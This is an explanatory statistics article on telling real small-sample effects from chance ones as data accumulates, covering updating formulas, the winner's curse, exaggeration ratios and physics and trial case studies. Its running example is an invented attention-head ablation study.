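# Telling real small-sample effects from spurious ones by how effect sizes and rankings change as data is added

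## What is the rule, and what does it take for granted?

Researchers often notice an effect in a small amount of data and have to decide whether to believe it. For example, a drug seems to help a dozen patients, or switching off one part of a neural network seems to worsen its answers to 20 test questions. A common rule of thumb is to collect more data and see how the effect changes. An effect produced by chance should shrink as the sample grows, or drop in rank among the other candidates, while a real one should stay about the same size or get stronger.

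Put that way it sounds like one idea, but it contains four separate claims:

- A chance effect shrinks. Its measured size moves towards zero as data comes in.
- A chance ranking reorders. Candidates that came top by luck fall back, and others take their places.
- A real effect holds. Its measured size stays roughly where it was.
- A real effect strengthens.

The claim that real effects strengthen as data is added is ambiguous. It can mean that the estimated effect gets larger, or that the evidence that it exists gets stronger while its size stays the same. Someone who confuses the two may expect real effects to grow, which is a much stronger claim than expecting them to last.

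### An example with 100 attention heads

These quantities are easier to understand through an invented example from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. An attention head is a small unit inside a language model that carries information from earlier words to the word the model is currently processing. A prompt is text that someone gives the model as input. Ablation means removing or replacing the output of one part of the network to see how the network's behaviour changes.

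The simplest kind of ablation sets a head's output to zero. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does this to groups of heads and records the result for each prompt as a logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with a reference average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) discusses both kinds.

Suppose a researcher has a model with 100 attention heads. This is a realistic number, since GPT-2 small, which *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines, has 144. She ablates each head in turn on the same 20 prompts and records how far the logit difference falls on each prompt. For the head with the largest effect, the fall averages 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.50 across prompts.

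The 20 prompts are her sample, and the population she cares about is all the prompts of this kind she might have used. The heads are the candidates she is comparing, so testing more heads does not make the sample larger.

Dividing the mean fall by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.28 / 0.50 = 0.56 standard deviations. This helps because raw units are often hard to interpret. In *Thinking about answering questions with data*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, Crump gives the example of a questionnaire on which one group scores 50 for happiness and another scores 60. Whether that ten-point difference is large depends on whether it is a whole standard deviation or a tenth of one.

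The figure of 0.56 is an estimate, a value computed from these particular prompts. *The statistical significance filter* (2019) describes the magnitude of an estimate, in a perfectly designed study, as a sum:

estimate = true effect + sampling error

Sampling error is the part of a result that comes from which items happened to be sampled. The researcher cannot see it, but she can work out its typical size, called the standard error. For an average of n independent items, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. Here it is 0.50 / √20, or about 0.11 on the raw scale, which is 0.22 standard deviations. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, she would need 80 prompts to halve it.

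The z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error, 0.56 / 0.224 = 2.5. If she had chosen this head before running anything, that would be respectable evidence, because a head with no true effect reaches a z-score of 2.5 or more only about 6 times in 1,000.

But she did not choose that head beforehand. She tested 100 heads and picked the one with the highest score, so she needs to know how high the top score would be if none of the heads had an effect. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the average distance between the largest and smallest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, which z-scores follow when there is no effect. That distribution is symmetric around zero, so the largest of 100 pure-noise z-scores is on average half that distance, or about 2.5, the same as the score of the researcher's top head.

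The benchmark rises slowly with the number of candidates. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed an average maximum of 2.25 for 50 draws and 3.04 for 500. They warn against a popular shortcut, √(2 log n), which gives values that are too high. For 100 heads it would give 3.03, so a researcher who relied on it would overestimate the maximum that noise usually produces.

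In a model where all 100 heads are irrelevant, the top one scores 2.5 or more about 46% of the time. If the researcher would have been just as interested in a head whose removal improved the answers, the chance of a score at least that extreme in either direction is about 71%. Both figures assume that the heads are independent and the standard deviation is known. But she has to estimate the standard deviation from the same 20 prompts, which makes extreme scores more common and raises the 46% to roughly two-thirds. Her top head may still matter, but her result so far looks much like what a model with no relevant heads would produce, so it is natural for her to want more prompts.

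### Chance effects and artefacts

People who apply the rule usually say that it separates real effects from spurious ones, but an effect can be spurious in two ways, and extra data addresses only one of them.

A chance effect comes from the items that happened to be in the sample. The head's average effect across the population of prompts is zero, but its average over the 20 prompts the researcher drew is above or below zero. Another 20 would give a different average, and over many prompts the average tends toward zero.

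An artefact comes from a flaw in the design or the measurement. Suppose the code that ablates the top head also wipes part of its neighbour's output by mistake. The model's answers really do get worse, and they will get worse on the next 2,000 prompts too, because the same bug affects each run. Adding data doesn't average this error out. The rule is designed to catch chance effects, so an artefact can easily pass it.

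The distinction matters in ablation work. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* audits and repairs a head-ablation implementation before making any claim about what a head does. It concludes with three requirements for interpreting a single-head result causally. Two guard against artefacts: a check on what the intervention does inside the network, and a continuous performance measure that is not already at its limit. The third, which bears most directly on chance, is a comparison with matched control heads on data not used to select the head.

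### Why the rule seems obvious

The rule is based on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of independent draws from one population settles towards the population's true average as the number of draws grows. For example, ten flips of a fair coin give 70% heads or more about 17% of the time, while a hundred flips do so about once in 25,000 attempts. Chance therefore often produces lopsided results in small samples, but very rarely in large ones.

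Crump's textbook extends the point to effect sizes with a simulation of thousands of experiments that had no true effect, using samples of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000. Crump kept only the experiments that passed the usual test for statistical significance (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would give a result at least this extreme less than one time in twenty). These false positives showed effects of around 0.8 standard deviations or more with 10 observations, but close to zero with 1,000. An effect must reach about 0.47 standard deviations to pass the test with 20 observations and only about 0.06 with 1,000, so a false positive from a small study will always look large.

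Crump's simulations give good reason to distrust large effects in small samples. They are weaker support for the rule, because Crump simulated separate experiments at each sample size, whereas the rule concerns a single estimate tracked as data is added. To use the rule, one has to know how such an estimate changes when the effect is real and when it is noise, and the two patterns have to differ enough to tell apart.

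Intuition is a poor guide to this. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with z = 2.23. They then asked how likely it was that 10 more subjects, analyzed separately, would give a significant result on a one-tailed test (one that looks for an effect only in the predicted direction). The median answer was 0.85.

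Calculation gives a much lower probability of success, about 0.47. If the true effect is as large as the first 20 subjects suggested, the z-score of a new group half that size will centre on 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58, which is slightly below the 1.645 that the test requires. The respondents were at professional meetings in fields that use statistics every day, yet they were far too confident that 10 subjects would behave like the population.

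That error shapes what people expect new data to show. If the researcher with 100 heads believes that a sample of 20 prompts is representative, she will take 0.56 as roughly the head's true effect. When 80 more prompts lower the estimate, as often happens with real effects too, she will conclude that the head was a fluke.

In later experiments with money at stake, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017, *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*) asked people about coin flips and found the same bias, along with a second one. Participants exaggerated how often short sequences come out balanced between heads and tails, and they underestimated how closely large samples approach the expected proportion. Both errors make small and large samples seem more alike than they are. The rule depends on the difference between them, so a person who applies it by eye is likely to trust the first 20 prompts too much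 and the next 2,000 too little.

### What has to be true for the rule to work

The rule assumes the conditions required by the law of large numbers and a few more: the items are independent, new items come from the same source as the old ones, nobody picked out the effect because it was large, and the measurement is unbiased.

Prompts written from templates can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the researcher's 20 prompts are really four sentences, each in five versions with different names filled in, and the head affects all five versions of a sentence identically. She then has only four independent items, so the standard error is 1/√4, or 0.5 standard deviations, and the z-score drops from 2.5 to about 1.1. Adding more versions of the same four sentences would barely change the estimate, and she could easily mistake that stability for evidence of a real effect.

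Changing the source of the prompts causes a different problem. If the first 20 prompts are short factual questions and the next 80 are long arithmetic problems, the estimate may fall because the head helps with facts and has no role in arithmetic. Such a fall shows where the effect applies and has little to do with chance. The instruction to add "more prompts of the same kind" is also vague, because even a single label can cover very mixed material. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that prompts for open-ended mathematical reasoning vary widely in length, in meaning and in the phase of reasoning they involve.

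The running example violates the condition on selection. The researcher is looking at this head only because it came top of 100, and a head is more likely to come top when sampling error has pushed its score up. Its estimate is therefore probably too high even if the effect is real, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Selection of some sort is normal in this research. For example, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* ablates the highest-ranked heads in groups of every size up to half of all the heads, and compares them with heads drawn at random. This control helps show whether the top heads matter more than ordinary ones, but it would not correct the inflation in a study that ranked heads by their ablation effect and then reported the effect from the same prompts.

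As for bias, the sum given earlier describes a perfect study. In a real one there is a further term:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

Adding prompts reduces only sampling error, not bias, and bias can hide an effect completely. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so ablating a head that matters for arithmetic would show no loss of accuracy, whether on 20 prompts or 20,000.

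Even when the code works and the measure is sensible, it can be unclear what an effect size represents. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely, not as a faithful measure of what they normally contribute. In its pilot experiments, the workable versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Two researchers could therefore ablate the same heads on the same prompts by different methods and get different effect sizes. Adding prompts would make each estimate more precise but would not resolve the difference.

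## How does an estimate move as data is added if the effect is noise, and if it is real?

Suppose the researcher ablates her top head on 20 more prompts and recomputes the effect from all 40. The first 20 are the prompts on which the head stood out, so any luck in that result still affects the new estimate. The estimate combines that fixed result with the result from the 20 new prompts, which depends on the head's true effect.

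### The updating formula

With n old items and m fresh ones, the cumulative estimate is a weighted average of the two means:

cumulative estimate = (n × old mean + m × fresh mean) / (n + m)

The researcher knows the old mean. She does not know the fresh mean yet, but if the fresh prompts are independent and come from the same source, its expected value is the true effect, which statisticians often write as δ. Putting δ in its place gives the estimate she should expect on average, given what she has already seen:

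expected cumulative estimate = (n × old mean + m × δ) / (n + m)

Statisticians who monitor clinical trials use the same arithmetic partway through a trial to judge whether it is still likely to succeed. In *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025) derive it from two totals, one for the patients so far and one for the patients still to come. These totals are independent because they have no patients in common. Adding patients therefore dilutes a lucky start, but the lucky start doesn't make later bad luck more likely.

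A single batch of fresh data will rarely land exactly on its expected value, so the researcher also needs to know how far the result can stray. Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional power and friends*, give the full distribution of the later z-score. Writing N for the total n + m, it is a normal distribution centred on

expected later z = √(n/N) × old z + (m/√N) × δ

with a standard deviation of √(m/N). The first term is what remains of the old result, and the second is what the fresh data should contribute. The formula treats the standard deviation across items as known, and so do the figures below.

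### Twenty more prompts, then sixty

If the head has no effect (δ = 0), the expected estimate after 20 more prompts is (20 × 0.56 + 20 × 0) / 40 = 0.28, half of what it was. The z-score falls by less, from 2.5 to 0.28 × √40 = 1.77, because the standard error also falls, from 0.22 to 0.16.

The z-score after 40 prompts varies around that 1.77 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so a head with no effect still ends up above 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance, about 39% of the time. If the researcher analyzed the 20 fresh prompts alone, the same head would pass that cutoff only 2.5% of the time.

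If the head's effect is real but half as strong as it first looked (δ = 0.28), the expected estimate is (20 × 0.56 + 20 × 0.28) / 40 = 0.42. This is 25% lower than the first estimate, but the z-score rises to 2.65. The researcher should expect 0.56 again only if the true effect equals the first estimate, and the z-score would then rise to about 3.5.

With 60 fresh prompts instead of 20, the cases separate further:

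| True effect | Expected estimate, 40 prompts | Expected z, 40 prompts | Expected estimate, 80 prompts | Expected z, 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.77 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| 0.28 | 0.42 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 5.0 |

After 80 prompts, the estimate falls to 25% of its first value if the head has no effect, and to 62.5% if the true effect is 0.28. Because it falls in both cases, a researcher who treats any fall as a sign of chance would discard a head whose real effect is half as large as first estimated.

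How far the estimate falls is more informative than whether it falls, though one small batch may not be enough to distinguish noise from a real effect. After 20 fresh prompts, the estimates expected in the two cases are 0.14 apart, while chance typically moves the result by about 0.11 in either direction. After 60, they are 0.21 apart and the typical scatter is just under 0.10.

### Which quantity should strengthen

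*Conditional power and B-values*, a chapter in the manual for the trial-planning statistics package gsDesign, distinguishes the size of an effect from the evidence for it. An estimate from n items, in standard deviation units, has the true effect as its mean and a variance of 1/n. The z-score has a mean of √n times the true effect and a variance of 1. As data is added, the estimate stays centred on the true effect and varies less around it, while the z-score keeps the same spread and its mean moves away from zero if there is a true effect.

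A real effect strengthens with more data in the sense that its z-score should rise, doubling with each fourfold increase in data if the first estimate was accurate. The size of the effect should not rise. If it keeps growing with the sample, either the first estimate was too low by chance or the later items differ from the earlier ones.

The claim that a real effect holds its size is correct for an effect that nobody selected. If the researcher had named one head before running anything, its first estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high, so further prompts would lower it about half the time. But her actual head ranked first out of 100, so its estimate is more likely to fall than to rise.

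If a head has no effect, its estimated effect shrinks towards zero as prompts are added, but its z-score does not. At 2,000 prompts, as at 20, the z-score is a draw from the same standard normal distribution, with a 5% chance of falling above 1.96 or below -1.96. More data therefore leaves the false positive rate at a fixed cutoff unchanged, but it makes the false positives smaller, as Crump's simulations showed.

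### Why noise fades slowly in a cumulative estimate

When δ is zero, increasing the sample from n to N prompts multiplies the expected estimate by n/N and the expected z-score by √(n/N), so the z-score falls more slowly. If a head with no effect has a z-score of 2.5 at 20 prompts, its expected z-score at 100 prompts is still 1.1, while its expected estimate has fallen by four-fifths to 0.11. The expected z-score does not fall to 0.5 until 500 prompts.

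In 2015 the two large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both recorded an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV (a unit physicists use for the mass of particles), which suggested an unknown particle. Lenzi (2016), in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, reports that the excess in ATLAS's 2015 data, after reprocessing, had a z-score of 3.4, which physicists write as "3.4 sigma". The 2016 data, almost four times as large, showed no significant excess at that mass. When ATLAS analyzed both years together, the largest excess in that region was still 2.3 sigma.

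If the z-score grows with the square root of the number of collisions, the updating formula roughly predicts the combined result. The 2015 data made up 3.2 of the 15.4 units in the combined set. If the 2015 excess was pure noise, the combined z-score should have been 3.4 × √(3.2/15.4), or about 1.5 sigma, give or take 0.9. If a particle was producing a signal as strong as the 2015 data suggested, it should have been about 7.5 sigma, or about 4.5 if the signal was half as strong. The observed 2.3 is close to the noise prediction and far from the others. It also somewhat overstates the evidence for a particle, because it is the highest value over a range of masses and widths.

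By then few physicists took the bump seriously. Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC* reported that it had diminished to "statistical insignificance" at about 2 sigma. But someone who saw only the combined figure, in a field where 1.96 sigma counts as a discovery, might have published it. Most of the remaining excess came from the 2015 collisions that had first drawn attention to it.

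Old data also makes a plot of the cumulative estimate look more stable than the evidence justifies. Each new item moves the average by its distance from the current mean divided by the new total. A prompt that lies one standard deviation from the mean shifts the estimate by about 0.05 standard deviations when it is the 21st prompt and by 0.005 when it is the 201st. The curve therefore flattens as the sample grows, whether the effect is real, absent or the product of a bug. Neighbouring points on the curve also share nearly all their data. The estimates at 200 and 220 prompts have 200 prompts in common, so their agreement only weakly confirms the estimate.

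### Real effects that weaken on the way up

The z-score of a real effect should rise as data is added, so keeping the effects whose z-scores rise and dropping the rest works better than judging by changes in effect size. But this rule can wrongly drop real effects that are much smaller than they first appeared.

By the updating formula, doubling the sample raises the expected z-score only if the true effect is more than 41% of the first estimate. If the sample quadruples, the threshold is a third. For a sample that grows from n to N, it is 1 / (1 + √(N/n)). This threshold falls as data is added, so a weak real effect should lose significance at first and recover it later.

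Suppose the head's true effect is 0.15 and its z-score at 20 prompts is 2.5. As prompts are added, the expected z-score falls to about 2.2 at around 55 prompts, returns to 2.5 at about 150, and reaches 3.7 at 500. A researcher who stopped at 80 prompts would see a smaller estimated effect and a lower z-score than at 20, even though the effect is real.

Chance can also move the z-score in the wrong direction. For a head with a true effect of 0.28, the z-score should rise from 2.5 to 2.65 after 20 more prompts, but it falls about 41% of the time. It rises about 15% of the time for a head that also starts at 2.5 but has no effect.

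The discovery of the Higgs boson included a dip of this kind. In February 2012, ATLAS's *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* reported an excess near 126 GeV with a local significance of 3.5 sigma. Local significance measures how surprising a bump is at one particular mass. The global significance, which allows for the chance of a bump anywhere in the range searched, was 2.2 sigma. A real Higgs boson of that mass would have produced a local excess of 2.5 sigma on average, so the first result was higher than the theory predicted.

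By July the local significance had fallen to 2.9 sigma and the global significance to about 1 sigma, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012). The global probability of background alone producing such an excess was then around 15%. Both papers used collisions from 2011, so changes in the analysis may account for as much of the fall as added data does.

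The same month, *Observation of a new particle* (2012) added collisions from 2012 and reported a global significance of 5.1 sigma. It estimated the signal strength at 1.4 ± 0.3 times the theoretical prediction, which is compatible with the prediction. The particle was real, but the change between February and early July would have misled anyone who judged it by that change.

Some cases stay ambiguous. *Search for a standard model-like Higgs boson* (2024) describes an excess near 95.4 GeV in data that the CMS detector recorded in 2016. Recalibrating the detector raised the local significance of the excess from 2.8 to 3.3 sigma with no new data. Adding the 2017 and 2018 data then lowered the local significance to 2.9 sigma, and the global significance was 1.3 sigma.

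If, for simplicity, we treat the three years as equal in size, pure noise should have brought the excess down to about 1.9 sigma, give or take 0.8, and a signal of the original strength should have raised it to 5.7. The observed 2.9 is consistent with a real signal about a quarter as strong as it first looked, but also with noise that happened to fluctuate moderately upward in the later data. By this rule, the data count fairly firmly against a particle of the original strength, but they can't distinguish a weak particle from none.

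### Choosing a value for the true effect

All these predictions require a value for δ, which is unknown. The effect seen so far is a poor guide to δ in small samples, although it is the natural choice. *Conditional power and B-values* gives an example from a clinical trial called CAPTURE. It uses the same results from the first 350 patients to calculate, under three assumptions, the chance that the trial would cross its threshold for success at 700 patients. The chance was 10% if the treatment had no effect, 56% if it had the effect the planners assumed, and 91% if the effect seen so far was the true one.

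Projecting the current trend can also wrongly suggest that a trial will fail. Ortega-Villa and colleagues describe LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the drug nintedanib in lung cancer. About halfway through, the rate of disease progression or death was only 8% lower on the drug than on placebo (z-score about 0.73). If that trend continued, the trial had roughly a 10% chance of reaching statistical significance, and its monitoring board recommended that enrollment stop. In the final analysis, the reduction was 17% and statistically significant (p = 0.0435).

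Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that under the effect the trial's planners had originally assumed, the chance of success at the halfway point was 62%. Sampling error may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the halfway analysis relied on the investigators' own judgments of whether the disease had progressed, while the final one used a central review. Still, the case runs against the usual expectation that early estimates are too high, since an estimate that nobody selected for being large can just as easily start too low.

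### How long an estimate takes to settle

The estimate of a real effect should settle as data is added, so it helps to know how much data that takes. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) examines this for correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together on a scale from −1 to 1. It opens with an online study in which participants filled in several questionnaires. The correlation between "hope of power" and "fear of losing control" was .69 after 20 participants and .26 after 274, counting participants in the order in which they happened to take part. Both correlations were highly significant (p < .001).

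The updating formula suggests that the relationship was probably real, although by the rule of thumb an effect that loses 62% of its size looks like a fluke. If the later 254 participants had shown no correlation at all, the cumulative figure would have dropped to about .05. For it to end at .26, they must have shown a correlation of around .23. These figures are approximate because correlations do not average exactly as means do. The z-score rose from about 3.5 to 4.4 while the correlation shrank. The estimate from the first 20 participants was probably about three times too high.

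Some other correlations in the same data went from significantly negative to nonsignificant, and some went from significant in one direction to significant in the other. A few barely changed from the start.

To measure stability, Schönbrodt and Perugini define a corridor around the true correlation, for example .10 on either side, and treat any deviation within it as tolerable. The point of stability is the sample size beyond which the estimate stays inside the corridor. In the questionnaire example, where the final estimate of .26 stands in for the unknown true value, the point of stability was 161 participants.

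They then simulated a population of a million cases with a known correlation and drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases from it. For each sample they computed the correlation at every size from 20 to 1,000 and found the last size at which it was outside the corridor. They repeated this for seven true correlations and three corridor widths, and reported the sample sizes after which 80%, 90% or 95% of the sample correlations stayed inside the corridor.

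When the true correlation is .2, which is close to the average in published personality and social psychology, it takes a sample of 238 to have 80% confidence that the estimate will stay within ±.10 of the true value as more data are added. The general advice is that samples should approach 250, and that fewer than 150 are rarely justified. The result holds up reasonably well with skewed distributions taken from real tests, which typically required samples about 2% larger.

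Schönbrodt and Perugini meant to define the corridor in Fisher Z units, which transform the correlation scale so that sampling error is about the same size whatever the true correlation is. But according to nicebread in *corEvol*, the online repository for the study's code, a misplaced parenthesis prevented the conversion, so the published simulations used ordinary correlation units. For a true correlation of .40, the corridor ran from .30 to .50 instead of the intended .313 to .481.

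The table shows selected sample sizes from the original study, with the result of the intended calculation in the last column.

| True correlation | ±.10, 80% confidence | ±.10, 95% confidence | ±.20, 80% confidence | ±.10 in Fisher Z units, 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 252 | 470 | 61 | 259 |
| .2 | 238 | 446 | 57 | 259 |
| .3 | 212 | 403 | 51 | 261 |
| .5 | 143 | 275 | 34 | 260 |
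| .7 | 65 | 129 | 20 | 261 |

The figures for small correlations hardly change, so the advice to aim for about 250 cases still holds. The finding that larger correlations settle earlier does not hold in general. In Fisher Z units, correlations of all sizes need about 260 cases, and the pattern in the other columns appears because large correlations have less sampling error on the ordinary scale. In their correction, the researchers argue for keeping the ordinary scale, which preserves the original numbers but changes the explanation for them.

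In *Introducing fastpos*, Titz rewrote the simulation independently and found that the estimate needs 237 cases to settle when the true correlation is .2. He also found a small bias in the original code, which ignored samples that had not settled by 1,000 cases and so slightly understated the number needed. Correcting this raises the number from 470 to about 478 for a true correlation of .1 at 95% confidence.

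These sample sizes depend heavily on the kind of effect. Titz calculates that for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two equal groups, the estimate needs 1,119 observations to settle within a corridor of ±0.1 with 80% confidence. The researcher's ablation effect is simpler because it is the mean of a single set of prompts. By a similar calculation, she would need roughly 260 prompts to be 80% confident that her estimate had come within 0.1 standard deviations of the truth and would stay there. About 165 would be enough if the estimate only had to be that close at that sample size, whether or not it stayed there as she added more prompts.

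No one can identify a point of stability while collecting data, because its definition depends on the true value and on all later estimates. If the final estimate is used in place of the true value, as in the questionnaire example, the curve always ends inside the corridor. An estimate also settles just as reliably when the true effect is zero. If the researcher's head has no effect, its estimate will probably be within 0.1 of zero by 260 prompts and stay there, but she should still expect to see 0.14 at 80 prompts.

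## Why do real effects shrink too, and by how much?

The updating formula implies that an estimate should fall whenever the true effect is smaller than the first estimate. Even a real effect is likely to be smaller than its first estimate if it was picked out because it looked large. This overestimation is called the winner's curse.

### The winner's curse and regression toward the mean

Suppose ten heads all have the same true effect of 0.28 standard deviations. On 20 prompts, each head's estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so on average the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.62 and the lowest about -0.06. The top head ranks first only because it had the most positive sampling error. A researcher who retests it on fresh prompts should expect about 0.28, less than half her first estimate, even though the head's effect is real and has not changed.

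The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. The curse can occur even when the analysis contains no mistakes. Each of the ten estimates is unbiased on its own, and the bias appears only when the researcher uses them to choose which head to look at.

Regression toward the mean is the more general pattern. If two measurements share a stable component and each has its own noise, items that are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. The order of the measurements doesn't matter. If the researcher picked the top head on prompts 21 to 40 and then checked its result on prompts 1 to 20, she should expect a lower figure there too. The lowest of the ten heads should rise on fresh prompts, though few researchers would retest it.

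### The exaggeration ratio

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose the exaggeration ratio as a measure of how large the overestimate is likely to be. If a study with a given design and true effect were repeated many times, the ratio would be the average size of the statistically significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. They also call it the expected Type M (magnitude) error.

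The ratio depends on the study's power, which is the probability of a significant result given the true effect. If θ is the true effect divided by the standard error, and c is the cutoff for significance (1.96 here), then approximately

average significant z-score = θ + φ(c − θ) / power

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This version leaves out significant results in the wrong direction, which are rare unless power is very low. Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derive an exact expression.

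For a head with a true effect of 0.28 tested on 20 prompts, θ is 0.28 / 0.224 = 1.25 and the power is 24%. The z-scores that reach significance then average 1.25 + 0.31 / 0.24, or about 2.5, which is an effect size of 0.57. Dividing this by the true effect of 0.28 gives an exaggeration ratio of about 2.0. The table gives exact results for several true effects, treating the standard deviation as known.

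| True effect | Power, 20 prompts | Average significant estimate, 20 prompts | Exaggeration ratio, 20 prompts | Exaggeration ratio, 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.52 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.15 | 10% | 0.54 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.28 | 24% | 0.57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.56 | 71% | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The average significant estimate hardly depends on the true effect. With 20 prompts, an estimate has to reach 0.44 to be significant, so significant estimates cluster a little above 0.44 whether the head's true effect is zero or 0.28. The researcher's estimate of 0.56 is typical of significant estimates in either case, so she can infer little from it about the size of the effect.

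Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration ratio always falls as power rises, which earlier work had shown only by simulation. They also proved that it rises as the cutoff becomes stricter. The usual protection against false positives when testing many candidates is a stricter cutoff, so it also increases the exaggeration of real effects that pass. If the researcher raised her cutoff to 3.48 to allow for 100 heads, far fewer irrelevant heads would pass, but if a head with a true effect of 0.28 passed, its estimate would average 0.86, about three times the true effect.

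Gelman and Carlin calculate a ratio of only 1.12 at 80% power, the level that public health studies usually aim for. They consider overestimation a problem mainly when power is below 50%, and many studies have power well below that. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main results of 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They could not observe any trial's true effect, but each z-score is the sum of θ and sampling error with a known distribution, so they could infer the spread of θ from the spread of the z-scores.

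The median power was 13%. When a trial with that power reaches significance, it overestimates its effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. At the 90th percentile, where power was 85%, the factor was 1.09. Most trials have 80% or 90% power to detect a benefit doctors would consider worthwhile, but many treatments turn out to do less than that, so Van Zwet and colleagues do not blame the low power on bad planning.

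They also report a figure of 1.7, the typical overestimate for a trial whose result is only just significant. This is lower than 2.9 partly because trials with more power reach significance more often, so a significant result is more likely to have come from one of them. Someone with a single just-significant result from this population should use 1.7, since she does not know her trial's power.

### Does a strong result from a weak study mean a strong effect?

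Many researchers reason that if an effect shows up despite few observations and noisy measurements, it must be strong, and better data would make it look even stronger. Gelman and Carlin describe a common belief that reaching significance with low power is especially impressive. Gelman (2018) describes a related argument, in which a researcher takes significance as proof that the sample was large enough. Researchers use large samples to reduce the standard error, and a significant result seems to show that the standard error was already small enough.

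The argument fails because noise can raise estimates as well as lower them. In a small sample, only large estimates can reach significance, as Crump's simulations showed. With 20 prompts, a true effect of 0.28 can reach the significance threshold of 0.44 only if sampling error raises the estimate by at least 0.16.

A large sample does not prevent this if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin examine a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The 8-percentage-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But research on sex ratios at birth has mostly found differences of around 1 point or less, and up to 3 points under famine and extreme poverty.

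If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would overestimate it eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction. If the true difference were 0.1 points, the average overestimate would be 77-fold and the chance of the wrong direction would be 46%. Detecting a difference that small would take at least a million parents.

The usual check, calculating the survey's power from the observed 8 points, would not have caught the problem, because the inflated estimate makes the sample look adequate. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking the assumed true effect from outside the study instead. This is hard to do for an attention head that nobody has examined before, and in such cases they advise trying a wide range of values.

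### Objections from Mayo and Lakens

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) that this way of talking about power invites a mistake. She points out that a test's power depends on which true effect is assumed. Suppose the null hypothesis is a mean of 150, the standard error is 1, and the observed mean is 152, which is just significant. The test has 17% power against a true mean of 151, so a mean of 151 would rarely produce a result this high. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the true mean is above 151. Someone who has learned to distrust significant results when power is low might conclude that it is poor evidence.

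Mayo also objects to treating the observed effect as the estimate. She would report a lower confidence bound, a value the true effect probably exceeds. For a head the researcher named in advance, the 97.5% lower bound would be 0.56 − 1.96 × 0.224, or 0.12.

Van Zwet replied in the comments that he accepts Mayo's claim about evidence but thinks she has misunderstood the argument about exaggeration, which concerns the average of estimates that reach significance. Reaching significance always takes some luck, and a lot when power is low, so these estimates are too high on average. This is true even if nobody knows the true effect.

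Gelman replied with a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycle. The standard error was about 8 points, so if only significant results are published, any published estimate had to be at least 16 points. Mayo agreed that this selection biases the observed effect upwards, and she considers the two positions compatible. When a result conflicts with what is known, she would look for violated assumptions, such as a search through many comparisons.

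The positions seem compatible, and they lead the researcher to the same conclusion. Her lower bound of 0.12 assumes that she tested one head. If she allows for having tested 100, the bound drops to about -0.22, and she can no longer claim that the head has any effect.

Daniel Lakens, a psychologist who writes on research methods, doubts that the exaggeration ratio is useful in practice. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), he expressed surprise that Gelman now says its value is mainly rhetorical, although the 2014 paper recommends calculating it both before and after a study. Gelman had already written in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he found it odd to recommend these tools to others but not typically use them himself.

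Gelman replied that he still recommends the ratio for regular use, and that by "rhetorical" he did not mean invalid. He developed the ratio to show what happens when people select results for significance, which he rarely does in his own work.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (Lakens et al., 2026) develops the criticism. It accepts that selection inflates effect sizes, but one of its objections is that a sceptic can always get a larger ratio by assuming a smaller true effect, so the calculation almost never proves the sceptic wrong. Lakens and his co-authors prefer to report the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, because it requires no assumption about the true effect. For the researcher's 20 prompts, that estimate is 0.44.

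They also warn against using the ratio to correct a single result, because it is an average over many hypothetical studies and the overestimate in any one of them can be much larger or smaller. They cite a study of a criminal justice programme that divided an estimated reduction in rearrests of 23.4 percentage points by a ratio of 1.2 and suggested the true figure might be 19.5.

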